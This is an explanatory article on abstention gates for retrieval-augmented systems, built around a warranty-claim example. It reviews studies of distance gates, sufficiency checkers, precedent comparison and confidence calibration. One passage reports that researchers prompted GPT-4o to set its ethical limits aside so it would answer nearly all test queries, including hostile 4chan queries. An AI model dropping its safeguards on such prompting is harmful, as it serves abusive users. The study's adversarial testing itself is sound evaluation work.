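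Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, in a study published in the ACL conference proceedings in July 2026, ran a broader test for retrieval systems. They built gates for 16 domains, including chess, cooking, law, COVID-19 vaccines and substance use. For each domain, half the test queries belonged to it and half came from other domains. The gates classified each new query by comparing it with example queries of both kinds. One type of gate drew a ball around the query in the PCA space, took a majority vote of the examples inside, and rejected the query if the ball was empty. Other gates used standard classifiers, and four were established methods.

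The study tests 16 gates on four groups of data, and 50 of the 64 accuracy figures are above 0.9. But recognizing that a cooking question doesn't fit stored chess material is about as easy as this task gets. The researchers also tried two harder sources of out-of-domain queries: hostile queries written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and real ones from an incident in which users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, attacked a vaccine chatbot.

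| Gate for the COVID-19 store | Queries from other domains | Generated attacks | Real 4chan queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.990 | 0.944 | 0.761 |
| Nearest neighbours (*k* = 3) | 0.976 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| Ball in PCA space | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.761 |
| Gaussian mixture in PCA space | 0.937 | 0.806 | 0.607 |
| ODIN, which uses a classifier's confidence | 0.966 | 0.849 | 0.353 |

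(The PCA rows show the better of the two ways of choosing directions on the first column for the ball, and the version that keeps the most variation for the mixture.)

The 4chan results look even worse on inspection. Some of the raw 4chan queries were ordinary questions that the store could answer, so the researchers labelled 201 queries by hand for the test. Several gates that scored about 0.76 on this set found no neighbours for more than 99% of the raw queries, so they rejected nearly all of them. That suggests that about three-quarters of the labelled queries were out of domain. If so, a gate that rejected every query would also score about 0.76, and the best score in the whole study was 0.771.

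The training examples are probably part of the trouble. The gates in the 4chan test were trained on generated attacks as examples of out-of-domain queries. Generating examples is a popular way around the lack of representative out-of-domain data, which Lang and colleagues call a major challenge for the field. But a gate can learn the style of the generated examples without learning the boundary of the store. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that generated queries may be too easy to tell apart from real ones, with few hard cases near the boundary.

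### What the gates did in a working system

The researchers then compared gates in a complete retrieval system for COVID-19 questions. They used 150 in-domain questions, which GPT-4o had reworded to sound natural, and 150 queries from the 4chan attack. Their preferred gate was a Gaussian mixture, which models the embeddings as a combination of bell-shaped distributions. The alternative gave GPT-4o in-domain questions and generated attacks, then asked it whether each query was in domain.

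| Gate | In-domain queries accepted (of 150) | Out-of-domain queries caught (of 150) | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 134 | 48 | 26 microseconds |
| GPT-4o | 126 | 89 | 3.2 seconds |
| Ball in PCA space | 73 | 98 | 18 microseconds |
| Box in PCA space | 50 | 119 | 18 microseconds |

The mixture gate let through 102 of the 150 out-of-domain queries, a false acceptance rate of 68%. The ball and box gates caught more than GPT-4o did, but they turned away over half of the questions that the store could answer. GPT-4o had the best balance and got 215 of the 300 right, compared with 182 for the mixture. It was also more than 100,000 times slower. (The times for the other gates leave out the embedding step, which the search has to perform anyway.)

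The researchers tried several other prompts with GPT-4o, including one they improved with an automatic method, and none beat the original. Running the original prompt five times and taking a majority vote got one more query right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better, but they didn't test one.

The mixture gate's true error rate may be lower than 68%, because the 150 hostile queries came from the raw 4chan data and some were probably answerable. If the answerable share matched the one implied by the labelled set, about 35 were. Even if the gate accepted all 35, it would still have wrongly accepted 67 of the other 115, or 58%.

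Human raters also scored the system's answers from 1 to 5. Average relevance fell from 4.71 on in-domain queries to 4.37 on out-of-domain ones. Average correctness went from 4.43 to 4.38, a difference well within what chance could produce. Results for the substance-use store were similar, with a larger drop in relevance.

Out-of-domain answers may still be unsafe to rely on. GPT-4o also rated the answers, but its prompt for correctness contained only the answer and not the question, so a true statement that missed the point could get full marks. GPT-4o's correctness ratings did fall in some versions of the analysis. In one that kept 18 answers the main analysis had left out because nobody could judge them scientifically, the average fell from 4.75 to 4.47. A warranty predictor also can't give a harmless, true answer to a different question, because a prediction such as "upheld" is about the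 claim in hand and is either right or wrong.

The test is weak evidence of how often the model would have abstained by itself. To get as many answers as possible, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to set its ethical limits aside, and it answered 297 of the 300 queries.

### What still gets through

Half of the test queries were out of domain, a much larger share than most operators should expect. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 queries are out of domain and that each gate performs as it did in the test.

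With the mixture gate, the system accepts 900 × 134/150 = 804 in-domain queries and 100 × 102/150 = 68 out-of-domain ones, so 7.8% of the 872 accepted queries are out of domain. With GPT-4o, it accepts 756 in-domain queries and about 41 out-of-domain ones, so the share is 5.1%. Without a gate, the share would be 10%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of all queries that are out of domain, $f$ the false acceptance rate and $a$ the share of in-domain queries that the gate accepts, then the share of accepted queries that are out of domain is

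$$\frac{\pi f}{\pi f + (1 - \pi)\,a}$$

| Out of domain before the gate | After the mixture gate | After GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 43.2% | 32.6% |

The mixture gate lowers the out-of-domain share of accepted queries by only about a quarter or less at any of these rates, because it accepts out-of-domain queries nearly as often as in-domain ones. The formula also explains why catching more out-of-domain queries isn't always better. The box gate caught 119 of the 150, the most of any gate, but at a 10% rate 6.4% of what it accepts is out of domain, which is worse than GPT-4o's figure. This is because it also rejects so many in-domain queries that the out-of-domain ones make up a larger share of what it accepts.

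At the 10% rate, the mixture gate rejects 128 queries, but 96 of them, or three in four, are in domain, meaning that the store covers them. GPT-4o rejects more in-domain queries, 144, but also rejects 27 more out-of-domain ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and whether users will wait three more seconds.

### Predicting retrieval quality from the scores

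A gate can also use the whole list of similarity scores from a search to predict whether it found anything useful, without reading the results. Researchers call this *query performance prediction*.

Veselý (2026), in *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification*, a student research project at the Czech Technical University in Prague, describes the score patterns that different retrieval failures produce. If the store lacks the information, the scores tend to be low and flat. If the store has it but the query uses unfamiliar wording, the scores often show one weak peak or a gentle plateau. A question that needs several documents often produces several moderate peaks, with none clearly highest.

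The project trained a small classifier on 24 features, including the shape of the list, properties of the query and the general level of similarity in the collection. It tested the classifier on 14,514 queries about business documents, which the system searched as page images. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful search gets a better score than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The classifier reached 0.856, compared with 0.835 for an older set of score-based methods and 0.649 for a locally run language model that read the pages.

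So the scores contain a good deal of information, but the extra features improved on older methods by just 0.02. The language model's poor result may be due more to that particular model than to the approach of reading the pages. On a second collection, of Czech nuclear regulations, combining the classifier with a language model reached 0.931, better than the classifier alone, although the queries there were synthetic.

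Veselý suggests using the prediction to sort queries into three groups. The system answers those with high scores, abstains or asks a person about those with low scores, and has a language model read the retrieved pages for the rest. This keeps the slow check for the cases where it may change the decision. But the classifier learned to predict whether any of the first ten results was relevant. A relevant page may not settle the question, so a query can score high and skip the slow check even when the retrieved pages don't answer it.

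### The three warranty claims

Suppose the retailer sets cut-offs that pass 95% of its reference claims. These are a top similarity of at least 0.79 and a distance to the fifth-nearest decision of at most 0.70.

| Claim | Top similarity | Reference claims at or below it | Distance to fifth neighbour | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine in a home | 0.86 | 128 of 200 | 0.62 | Answers |
| Washing machine in a laundrette | 0.84 | 92 of 200 | 0.63 | Answers |
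| Electric scooter | 0.52 | 0 of 200 | 1.03 | Abstains |

Either score stops the scooter claim easily, and either one passes the laundrette claim. The full list of scores doesn't help, because the laundrette's five similarities, from 0.84 down to 0.80, are close to the home's, which run from 0.86 down to 0.81. Raising the retailer's cut-off to 0.85 would stop the laundrette claim, but it would also stop at least 92 of the 200 reference claims, all of which the stored material supports.

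The gate does not detect the difference because an embedding summarises a whole text, and the home and laundrette claims differ only in a few words about where the machine is. A good embedding model therefore places them close together. The model has no information about this retailer's warranty, so nothing marks the place of use as more important than, say, the colour of the machine.

The choice of score can make this better or worse. Every stored decision about door seals concerns a home, so the place of use hardly varies in that part of the store. PCA that keeps the directions with the most variation will tend to discard such a feature, as it did with the second number in the earlier example. In principle, Mahalanobis distance should instead magnify a small departure from what the stored cases have in common. But this works only if the embedding records the place of use distinctly and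 the store is large enough to estimate the spread in hundreds of directions.

Evidence from news articles suggests that builders shouldn't count on it. Uppaal and colleagues split one collection of articles by topic, so the in-domain and out-of-domain texts differed only in subject. With a cut-off that passed 95% of the in-domain articles, the nearest-neighbour gate let through 84.5% of the out-of-domain articles and the Mahalanobis gate let through 93.9%. The AUROC was 0.82 for nearest neighbours and 0.55 for Mahalanobis, which is little better than chance. Both methods were almost perfect on texts from other collections, and a difference in topic is still much larger than the difference between a home and a laundrette.

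Further training of the embedding model can help. After the researchers trained RoBERTa to tell the in-domain topics apart, the nearest-neighbour gate accepted 46.5% of the out-of-domain articles, which is a large improvement but still nearly half. The retailer could similarly train an embedding model to separate household from business claims, but it would need to know beforehand that the distinction matters and have labelled examples of both. The next near miss might involve a different distinction, such as whether an unauthorised mechanic had repaired the product. A distance gate does not check whether the retrieved decisions settle the question, so a more general solution is to read them and find out.

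## Checking whether the retrieved material settles the question

Another kind of gate reads the retrieved text to check whether it settles the question. This is usually slower than measuring distance, but it can catch cases like the laundrette claim, where the text is similar to the case but doesn't settle it.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google Research article, gives the example of a user who asks which famous laboratory had a room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. One retrieved passage explains what a 404 error is and lists common causes, such as a mistyped address. It is highly relevant but doesn't answer the question. Another passage answers it by placing the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

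### What counts as sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define the idea formally. For a question $Q$ and retrieved text $C$,

$$(Q, C) \text{ is sufficient} \iff \text{some } A' \text{ is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C$$

"Plausible" here means that $A'$ could be an answer to the question. For example, $A'$ must be a place if the question is about someone's birthplace. Text is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if answering the question requires specialist knowledge that the text doesn't provide.

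Relevance is a weaker condition than sufficiency, since it only requires the text to be about the same subject as the question. Entailment is stricter in one respect, because it requires the text to support a particular answer someone has already supplied. A gate can check sufficiency before anyone has proposed an answer, which is useful because nobody knows the outcome of a new case yet. Text that entails an answer is also sufficient, but sufficient text may not entail the answer on record. This can happen when two people share a name and the text is about one while the recorded answer is about the other.

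The definition also allows sufficient text to be false. The CERN passage is probably an example, because the story about room 404 appears to be a myth. A sufficiency check therefore doesn't protect against errors in the store. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* describes a possible safeguard in which the model answers once with the retrieved text and once without it. The system abstains if the answers conflict, unless the unaided answer is weak. This wouldn't help the retailer much, because the model has no independent knowledge of past warranty disputes.

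Joren and colleagues test the definition on awkward examples. Suppose the question is "What country does Ali live in?" and the text says only that Ali lives in Paris. The text is insufficient because he might live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, because that train could only have left from Paris, France.

Suppose the question is what sport Mia plays, and the text says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this text as sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. That works for an assistant that can give both answers. A system that has to return one prediction would be guessing which Mia the user means, so its builder should treat such text as insufficient until the user clarifies.

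If a text says only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it doesn't establish where Bob was born. It does if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Likewise, facts about a past case settle a question about a new one only when something connects those facts to the question.

### How accurately a model can check

Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to check whether a text is sufficient to answer a question. They told it to list the smaller questions it would need to answer, including any assumptions hidden in the main question, then to answer them one by one and give a verdict. They tested it on 115 pairs of questions and texts that they had labelled by hand. They chose hard examples, in which even insufficient texts often mentioned the person or place in the question.

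| Method | Accuracy | Needs the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | 93.0% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained to rate text | 87.8% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions only | 87.0% | No |
| Entailment model | 82.6% | Yes |
| Searching the text for the correct answer | 80.9% | Yes |

An accuracy of 93% on 115 examples means eight errors. The reported precision and recall imply that four were insufficient texts judged sufficient and four were the reverse. With so few examples, the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 87% to 96%.

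A harder test by Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) produced lower figures, even with a newer model. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* compares sufficient and insufficient versions of the same material from six datasets. In some pairs, the insufficient version replaces a passage that the answer depends on with a related one. In others, the passage stays the same, but the question changes to one it doesn't answer. A checker scores 1 on a pair if it rates the sufficient version higher, 0.5 if it rates them equally, and 0 otherwise.

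Chen and colleagues ran Joren and colleagues' prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which averaged 0.784. This checker only answers yes or no, so a pair scores 1 when both labels are right, 0.5 when one is, and 0 when neither is, and the average equals the share of labels it got right, about 78%. It scored lowest, 0.676, on invented news stories with a needed passage deleted. Some of the gap from 93% may be due to the labels, which come mostly from how the pairs were constructed and not from people applying the definition.

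A checker's score depends heavily on which examples of insufficient evidence are used to test it. On one dataset, counting how many of the question's words appeared in the passage scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but 0.573 when people had written them about that passage. So a builder who tests a checker only on unrelated material will learn little about how it handles passages that are on topic but don't answer the question.

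Chen and colleagues' own checker, RINSE, combines three signals. The first is whether each part of the question has a match somewhere in the passages, and the second is whether any passage contains a phrase that looks like an answer. For the third, a small language model processes the passages together, and RINSE compares the model's internal state with states it has produced for sufficient and insufficient evidence. RINSE averaged 0.837 and typically took 36.5 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

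That is fast enough to run on every case, but RINSE was a weak gate. The researchers put it in front of 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, each instructed to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Without RINSE, the models still answered an average of 63.6% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and the best model answered 40.0%. With RINSE, the average fell to 51.1%, but the models also answered fewer of the questions with sufficient evidence, down from 86.1% to 78.3%.

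Judging passages one at a time can cause errors. If an answer depends on two facts in separate retrieved passages, a checker that requires one passage to be sufficient alone will wrongly reject the set. The checker might also accept a set because one passage looks supportive, and miss that another contradicts it.

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) judges the whole set of retrieved passages against a draft answer. A small model first estimates whether each passage supports the draft, refutes it or does neither. A second step combines these estimates, taking into account how much the passages disagree, and labels the draft "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". The system answers only when the label is "supported" and the score is high enough.

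On questions that need several facts from Wikipedia, SURE-RAG reached an average F1 of 0.91 across the three labels. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Averaging the passage scores reached 0.65, and GPT-4o acting as a judge reached 0.73. But on a separate collection of hallucinated answers, GPT-4o was much better at finding the unsafe ones, with an F1 of 0.74 to SURE-RAG's 0.33. A checker trained on one kind of missing evidence may therefore do badly on another, so the retailer would need to test it on warranty claims.

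### What models did with insufficient text

Joren and colleagues also used their checker to study models from 2024 and reported that the models abstained less often when given retrieved text.

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

The drop alone isn't evidence of a fault. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, so it makes sense to decline without documents. The checker rated the retrieved text sufficient for 77.4% of those questions, so a good model should abstain much less often once it has that text.

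A better measure is what the models do when the text is insufficient. The hand-labelled examples provide this measure, although only 52 of them have insufficient text.

| Model, given insufficient text | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
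| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

When the retrieved text was insufficient, the models noticed at least half the time but gave wrong answers in 15% to 40% of cases. They were also wrong in 3% to 25% of cases with sufficient text, so a sufficiency check removes only some of the errors.

Rashtchian and Juan report a more dramatic change for Gemma, whose wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no text to 66.1% with insufficient text. But the 10.2% appears to cover all the questions in a dataset, while the 66.1% appears to cover only those for which the search failed to find enough information. Those questions may be harder, so the increase probably overstates the effect of the insufficient text.

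Training the model to abstain didn't work well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples. In 400 of these, the text was insufficient, and the researchers replaced the answer with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining two to four facts, the trained model abstained on only 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training. Its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. This is one reason to put the decision in a separate gate.

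### Combining sufficiency with confidence

The simplest such gate would abstain whenever the checker rates the text insufficient. Joren and colleagues advise against this because the best models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time in those cases.

GPT-4o's results on MuSiQue show how many correct answers could be lost if a gate blocked every answer for which the checker rated the text insufficient. The checker gave that rating for 55.4% of the questions, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly. Out of every 100 questions, the gate would therefore block about 34 right answers and at most 21 wrong ones.

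Models get these questions right for several reasons. Often the model learned the answer in training, which Joren and colleagues think explains most of the cases. Partial text can also fill a gap in what the model already knows. Some questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a guess is right half the time. Sometimes the checker wrongly judged the text insufficient.

The loss also depends on the questions. The researchers chose the hand-labelled examples because they depend on the text, and when the text was insufficient, the models were right only 8% to 23% of the time. Abstaining whenever the text was insufficient would lose far fewer correct answers on these examples.

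Joren and colleagues' solution is to combine the checker's verdict with the model's own rating of its confidence. They use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Written as the probability that the answer is right, it is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 c + w_2 s)}}$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $s$ is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not. The weights come from fitting the formula to questions with known answers. The system answers when the probability is above a chosen threshold.

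Suppose the weights are $w_0 = -2$, $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$. An answer with a confidence of 0.5 and sufficient text gets a probability of 0.62. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 and insufficient text gets 0.67, so the system would rank the second answer higher.

Combining sufficiency with confidence usually worked better than using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that often need several facts, the combination raised Gemma's accuracy by more than 10% when the system answered only the questions it was most confident about. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. But for Gemma on MuSiQue, the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero, so the checker added nothing. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, and its confidence already identified most of the errors.

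For the warranty system, this combination has a serious drawback. A model that is very confident in "upheld" could get the laundrette claim through although the precedents don't settle it. The argument about lost right answers also has less force here, because many of those answers would be lucky guesses. The retailer should instead require sufficient precedents first, and then use confidence only to withhold more answers:

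$$\text{answer if } s = 1 \text{ and } c \ge t$$

where $t$ is the lowest confidence it will accept.

### When precedents are sufficient

A document can state the answer to a factual question, but a precedent only records how a different case ended. That outcome applies to the new case if the two cases are alike in every way that matters.

A system that predicts from precedents therefore has sufficient context when at least one past case matches the new one on the features that decide the outcome, and no equally good match ended the other way. A general checker may not apply this standard unprompted. Given the laundrette claim and four similar claims that succeeded, it could easily accept "upheld" as a plausible answer. The builder can make the standard explicit with a three-step procedure.

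The first step is to list the features that determine outcomes. For the retailer, these could include the type of product, the part that failed, the cause of the fault, the date of the report, the place of use and any earlier repairs. The list should draw on the warranty terms, the reasons given for past decisions and the people who decide claims, not only on the retrieved precedents. All five door-seal decisions concern homes, so comparing them would not show that the place of use matters.

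Next, the checker compares the new case with each precedent and marks every feature as the same, different or not stated. "Not stated" needs its own mark because a model may otherwise assume that a missing detail matches. A language model can do this step, but it should see the precedents without their recorded outcomes, because those outcomes can sway its judgment.

The last step is to check whether each difference or missing detail could reverse the outcome. A difference in the product's colour, for example, could not. The direction of the difference also matters. If a past claimant won after reporting the fault in month 20 of a two-year warranty, a claim reported in month 14 is at least as strong on that point. If the past claimant reported in month 5, the difference still doesn't matter, because both dates fall inside the warranty. But a report in month 26 could reverse the outcome, because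 it comes after the warranty ends.

The system abstains if every precedent differs from the case in a way that could change the outcome and nothing in the retrieved material rules that out. The checker doesn't have to establish that the difference would change the outcome.

A long list of features makes the system abstain more often. Suppose there are eight features, each precedent has an 80% chance of matching the case on each one, and the matches are independent. A precedent then matches on all eight only 17% of the time ($0.8^8$), and at least one of five precedents matches on all eight about 60% of the time. If any difference ruled out a precedent, the system would abstain on the other 40% of cases. The last step reduces these abstentions by discarding differences that can't matter, but the builder should also leave out features that rarely affect the outcome.

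None of the studies above tested this procedure on precedents. RINSE uses a similar check, which tests whether every part of the question has a match in the text. On its own, that check scored 0.861 on the HotpotQA pairs, where a related passage replaces a necessary one. Such a check might flag that none of the decisions mentions a laundrette, but it might equally flag that none mentions a green machine, so it can't replace the judgment about which differences matter.

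### The laundrette claim

Suppose the laundrette's owner also reported the failed seal within the two-year warranty. The comparison then looks like this.

| Feature | Laundrette claim | Four upheld precedents | One rejected precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and part | Washing machine, door seal | Same | Same |
| Date of report | Within the warranty | Same | Different: too late |
| Place of use | Laundrette | Different: home | Different: home |

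The claim in the rejected precedent failed because the claimant reported the fault too late. The four upheld precedents match this case except on the place of use. That difference could reverse the outcome, because a machine in a laundrette runs far more often than one in a home, and many warranties exclude business use. No precedent covers a business customer, so the system abstains.

For the claim about the home washing machine, the place of use also matches. The four upheld precedents don't differ from the claim in any other way that could change the outcome, and the late report explains why the fifth was decided differently, so the system can predict "upheld". Another householder's claim, which describes a failed seal in unusual words, also passes because the system compares the facts rather than the wording.

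Lawyers in common-law countries do something similar when they *distinguish* a precedent, arguing that an earlier decision doesn't govern a new case because the facts differ in a way that matters. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a husband's promise to pay his wife a monthly allowance, because the couple had made the arrangement as part of ordinary married life. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), another husband had promised in writing to transfer a house to his wife. The court distinguished *Balfour* and enforced the promise because the Merritts had separated before they made their agreement. A similarity search would probably place the two cases close together.

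But judges usually explain their decisions, which helps lawyers see which facts mattered. A warranty system that stores only facts and outcomes lacks this information, so the retailer should keep the reasons for each decision if it has them. Opposing lawyers can also argue that a difference is unimportant, whereas an automated checker may treat every unfamiliar detail as a reason to abstain.

The comparison also misses any feature that isn't on the list. If the retailer left off earlier repairs, a claim about a machine that an unauthorised mechanic had opened could pass every check.

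### When the nearest cases disagree

A much older rule uses only the outcomes of the nearest cases. Hellman (1970), in *The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option*, studied a classifier that looks at the $k$ nearest past cases, each of which belongs to one of two classes. It chooses a class only if at least $k'$ of the $k$ cases belong to it:

$$\text{answer if } \max(n_1, n_2) \ge k'$$

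Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of neighbours in each class. If neither reaches $k'$, the classifier rejects the case, meaning that it abstains. Hellman proved a bound on the rule's error rate in terms of the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve.

With five precedents and $k' = 4$, the warranty system answers the home washing-machine claim because four of the precedents were upheld. With $k' = 5$ it abstains, even though the precedents settle the claim. Counting outcomes treats the late-report precedent as ordinary disagreement, whereas comparing features explains why its outcome differed.

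The rule is useful when similar cases really do end differently, for example because people decide them inconsistently. But it says nothing about how far away the neighbours are. Five distant precedents can agree with one another by chance. Suppose 70% of all the decisions in the store were "upheld", and the five that the scooter claim retrieves are so irrelevant that their outcomes are like random draws. The probability that at least four of them agree is

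$$5(0.7^4)(0.3) + 0.7^5 + 5(0.3^4)(0.7) + 0.3^5 \approx 0.56$$

The system would therefore answer more than half of such claims. Even if it required all five to agree, it would answer about 17%.

This gap comes from the purpose of such rules. Dalitz, writing on rejection in nearest-neighbour classifiers, explains that Chow's early rule for rejecting uncertain cases assumed that all the classes were known beforehand and aimed to avoid probable errors among them. A scooter claim in a store of appliance decisions breaks that assumption. A distance gate covers such cases, so the two work well together. But neither can separate the laundrette claim from the home claim, because those claims retrieve the same five decisions and so produce the same vote.

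### Evidence that holds up against a misleading question

The person asking may also describe the case misleadingly. A claimant whose warranty excludes business use might write "since the warranty covers business use, will my claim succeed?", and the search would then favour documents that match her mistaken assumption.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, trained a gate for this problem. They had a language model rewrite factual questions, each in five misleading ways. Some versions contain a false assumption, such as calling the Mona Lisa Michelangelo's portrait in a question about who painted it. Others include a mistaken belief about the topic or an irrelevant remark. Another model then answered each version using one document at a time. A document's score is the share of versions the model answered correctly with it, so four right answers out of five give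 a score of 0.8.

Producing these scores for every new question would be slow, so the researchers trained a smaller model, the *evidence critic*, to predict them from the question and the document. Their system, CoRM-RAG, gives the answering model only documents whose predicted score is above a threshold. If no document qualifies, the system abstains.

They tested it on 3,610 questions that they had made misleading in the same three ways. Accuracy was 52.6% when the system answered everything, 62.0% when it answered the 80% with the highest scores, and 78.0% when it answered the top half. Compared with answering everything, answering only the top 80% loses about 3 correct answers per 100 questions and avoids 17 wrong ones, while answering only the top half loses about 14 correct answers and avoids about 36 wrong ones.

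| Questions answered | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0 |
| 80 | 49.6 | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 13.6 |

The first 20 abstentions prevent 17 wrong answers and lose only three right ones. The next 30 prevent about 19 wrong answers and lose nearly 11 right ones. An ordinary relevance model was much less useful for deciding when to abstain. When Liu and colleagues abstained on the questions it scored lowest, accuracy on the rest hardly improved.

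The test probably overstates the critic's accuracy, because the training and test questions contain the same kinds of distortion, although different language models wrote the two sets. Liu and colleagues also found that a critic trained without one kind of distortion did noticeably worse on it. Accuracy on questions containing false assumptions fell from 50.2% to 45.4% when the critic's training left out such questions.

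The critic also scores each document separately, and it was trained on factual questions whose answers a document can state outright. A decision about a door seal might hold up under every misleading phrasing and still concern use in a home. The critic could help the warranty system handle claimants who misdescribe the rules, but the retailer would still need to compare the precedents by place of use.

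## Estimating whether the model's answer is right

The claim about the home washing machine passes both the distance gate and the sufficiency check, but the model can still misread the dates and wrongly draft "rejected". To catch such mistakes, the gate needs an estimate of whether the draft is right. It can get one from the probabilities of the draft's words, agreement among repeated drafts, the model's assessment of its own draft, or how the answer changes when the model answers without the retrieved text.

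### Token probabilities

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the warranty model gives "upheld" a probability of 0.60 and "rejected" 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens. The gate can rescale these two probabilities to add up to 1, which makes the confidence in "upheld" 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

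Answers with several tokens need a rule for combining the probabilities. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compares a total with an average:

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_j \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$ given everything before it, and $L$ is the number of tokens. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a total log-probability of −1.02 and an average of −0.34. The total falls as an answer gets longer, and the average corrects for this. Researchers often report the average as *perplexity*, $e^{-s_{\text{avg}}}$, which is about 1.4 here and rises as the text becomes less likely.

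This signal takes almost no extra compute because the model already calculates the probabilities, although some hosted models don't provide them. However, a wrong answer can be very likely text. If the model misreads the dates in its written reasoning, "rejected" is the natural next word and may get a probability close to 1.

### Overconfidence on unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied this signal in a model trained on the question-answering dataset SQuAD. They tested the model on SQuAD questions mixed with questions from five other datasets. Abstaining on low probabilities worked poorly because the model was overconfident on questions from the other datasets.

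They therefore trained a second model, a *calibrator*, to predict when the first one would be wrong. The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the text and the probabilities of the five most likely answers. With the calibrator, the system could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it used the first model's probabilities directly. Out of 1,000 questions, that is 64 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones.

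The calibrator improved when its training data included out-of-domain questions, even when those questions came from a different domain than the test questions. This is encouraging for the retailer, which can't collect examples of every product it has never covered. Including some claims about garden furniture, for example, might help the calibrator with claims about scooters.

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) tested several methods more broadly, on 17 datasets with the language model BERT, and reported less favourable results. The tasks were answering questions, detecting duplicate questions or sentences, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. No method consistently and considerably beat the simplest one, which abstains when the model's most probable answer has too low a probability. Most methods helped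 slightly on familiar data but made results worse on datasets designed to fool the model.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on in-domain examples and left out the out-of-domain examples that Kamath and colleagues found most helpful. Varshney and colleagues also found that a calibrator clearly helped on one dataset. There, the model was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence followed from another, but only 76% of the time when it predicted "neutral", and the calibrator could use the predicted label. The retailer should check whether "upheld" and "rejected" predictions are equally reliable.

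The probabilities can also be unreliable for generated text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC articles. When given CNN articles, the model sometimes produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

The researchers tested whether perplexity could distinguish the new texts from BBC articles. They compared it with a *relative Mahalanobis distance*, which subtracts how far a text's embedding lies from general web text:

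$$\text{RMD}(w) = \text{MD}(w;\, \mu, \Sigma) - \text{MD}(w;\, \mu_0, \Sigma_0)$$

Here $w$ is the embedding of the generated summary and MD is a squared Mahalanobis distance. The first term uses the average and spread of the summaries in the training data, and the second uses the average and spread of summaries the model wrote for general web text. A positive value means the generated summary is closer to the web-text summaries than to the training summaries.

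| Source of the new texts | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Informal stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was worse than chance at flagging the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles as unfamiliar, because the model tended to be more confident on them than on the familiar BBC articles. Ren and colleagues report that perplexity works reasonably well for choosing which outputs to keep when the inputs are familiar, but that combining it with the distance works much better when they aren't. In a translation experiment, however, the distance failed to flag legal texts, which shared many words with the training data.

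### Confidence in predictions of court outcomes

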